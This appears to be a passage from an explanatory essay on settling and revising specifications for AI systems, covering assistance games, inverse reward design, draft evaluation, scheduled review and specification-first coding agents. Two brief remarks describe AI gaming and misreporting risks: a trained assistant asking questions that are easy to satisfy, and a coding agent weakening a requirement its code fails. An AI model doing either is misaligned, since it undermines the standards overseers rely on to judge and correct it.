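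*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a person who has to discover the value of each option by trying it. An assistant that correctly modelled how the person learns improved the results for all four imperfect ways of learning that the researchers tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option and chose it, apart from occasional slips, could lead to worse results than having no assistant.

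Assistance games don't fully avoid the problem of constructed preferences. In the original version, θ never changes and the human knows it from the start, so the game assumes the complete preference that Slovic doubts. The developer also has to settle part of the specification before the program starts, because he must decide which values of θ are possible, and the program will never ask about anything he leaves out.

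The developer loses a fixed text for the committee to approve. The committee can read the program's starting assumptions, but the program's behaviour in March will depend on everything the organiser has told it since September. If a singer asks why the rehearsal moved to the school, the developer has to reconstruct the assumptions the program was using that evening.

The standard is also less independent of the system, because the system now writes the questions that determine how people will judge it. *AssistanceZero* notes that assistance games remove incentives for deception, since the assistant and the user share a reward. That argument applies to an assistant that pursues the user's real reward, but a trained system pursues an estimate of it and might learn to ask questions whose answers are easy to satisfy.

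It is also more practical to keep asking questions after training than during it. Training a large neural network may involve millions of outputs that no one sees, so the organiser can't answer a question about each one. The developer needs a standard to train against, even if he expects the finished model to ask for further guidance.

### Passing on the uncertainty

One compromise is to settle the specification's text early but record the situations it was written for. Inverse reward design formalizes this by treating the developer's reward function as evidence about what the developer wanted in those situations, without assuming that the function applies everywhere.

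Suppose the developer tells the booking program to choose the cheapest room. He has two rooms in mind, the hall at £20 and the school at £30, and both are heated. Later an unheated barn becomes available for £5. A program that follows the instruction literally will book the barn.

A program that uses inverse reward design asks which preferences could have led the developer to write that instruction. If warmth is worth nothing to the organiser, "choose the cheapest" gives the right result for the two original rooms. If warmth is worth £40, it still does, because both rooms are warm. The instruction therefore says nothing about how much she values warmth. If the program considers both possibilities equally likely, it compares the rooms like this:

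| Value of warmth | Barn compared with hall |
|---|---|
| £0 | £15 better |
| £40 | £25 worse |
| Average | £5 worse |

The program stays with the hall. It can also calculate that asking is worth £7.50, because the answer has an even chance of letting it save £15. The organiser's winter bookings had a similar ambiguity, since two reward functions agreed until the weather changed. Here the program detects that the situation is new and acts cautiously.

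This method preserves a short text that people can inspect, but the developer also has to say which rooms he was thinking of, and warmth has to be among the features the program considers. The method can also be too cautious. If every new room differs from the old ones in some way, the program may never book any of them.

### Draft outputs before training

The developer can let some of the expected drift happen before he pays for training. He prompts an existing language model with the draft specification and shows the organiser sample outputs. She revises the text, and they repeat this until she stops finding problems. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study recommended that everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

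Another test by Shankar and colleagues suggests that a little human input can improve a set of checks. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system for writing checks, on 100 product descriptions written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. SPADE chose its own criteria and had the verdicts on all 100 descriptions. With EvalGen, the researchers chose the criteria and supplied only 16 verdicts. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for SPADE's nine, but both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs.

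Drafts from a prompted model won't show that training against a list of faults can lead a model to write empty emails. The developer can look for such problems by writing outputs that satisfy the specification's wording but defeat its purpose, then checking how they score.

He should also take the drafts from more than one source. If they all come from one weak model, the organiser may adjust her standard to match them, as Shankar and colleagues' participants may have done. A few emails that she wrote herself, mixed in without labels, would remind her what a good one looks like.

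### Scheduled revision

A specification can also be settled for a limited time. The developer fixes a first version, trains on it and sets a date to review it. Until then, he records every case in which the organiser overrules the filter. At the review, the two decide which changes to make and whether the improvement is worth the cost of retraining. If a shop loses £5 with each wrong rejection and retraining its filter costs £600, the new version would need to prevent at least 120 wrong rejections to cover that cost.

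People can learn from the system without the standard shifting unnoticed if the developer reruns the old test cases whenever someone proposes a change to the specification. The developer might tell the organiser that her change would reverse four of her 299 earlier verdicts, and she can then decide whether those verdicts were mistakes. If she wants to relax a rule, she should have to give a reason other than that the model keeps breaking it.

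The disadvantage is that known errors remain until the next review. For serious errors, the developer needs a faster remedy, such as a temporary rule that sends all addresses with plus signs to the organiser.

### Specification-first coding agents

Software developers who work with AI agents now use a similar approach. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a move from single prompts to written specifications that persist throughout a project. GitHub's Spec Kit tools divide the work into a specification, a plan, a list of tasks and the implementation. People can therefore inspect what an agent is supposed to build before it writes the code.

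Wang and Liu give an example of how much a short request can leave open. An online shop records each order as either active or cancelled, and "cancelled" covers both customers who changed their minds and payments that timed out. The shop wants a third status, "expired", for the timeouts. An agent can add the status quickly, but somebody still has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the timeout, and whether the old records contain enough information to separate the two kinds of cancellation. If two agents work from different versions of the definition, each can write code that is correct by itself but fails when combined with the other's.

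Wang and Liu propose refining the specification progressively rather than settling all of these questions before the agents start, but this is a hypothesis they have not tested.

*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents build operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs. The agents share a two-part document. The plan states the goals, what is outside the task, which code the agents may change and how to recognise success. The specification records what each component must do, what it may assume about the others and the order in which certain operations must happen. One agent writes this document from the developer's instructions and the existing code. Other agents write, review and correct the new code.

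The agents produced a complete operating system from about 8,000 lines of specification. It started up and passed all 70 functional tests. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on 11 bugs in Linux, where it was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. Eleven bugs are a small sample. The system also had specialised reviewers and a store of knowledge about operating systems, so the written specification may account for only part of the advantage.

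When a test or review reveals a mismatch between the specification and the code, the agents can revise either one. This is useful if the specification was wrong, but an agent could also weaken a requirement that its code fails to meet. Wang and Liu's framework suggests a safeguard, because it separates producing a change from the authority to accept it. An agent may propose a new requirement, but a responsible person has to approve it.

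Frequent revision is easier in coding than in training a large model. An agent can rewrite a component in minutes, and tests can often show whether it works, whereas retraining the model can take weeks.
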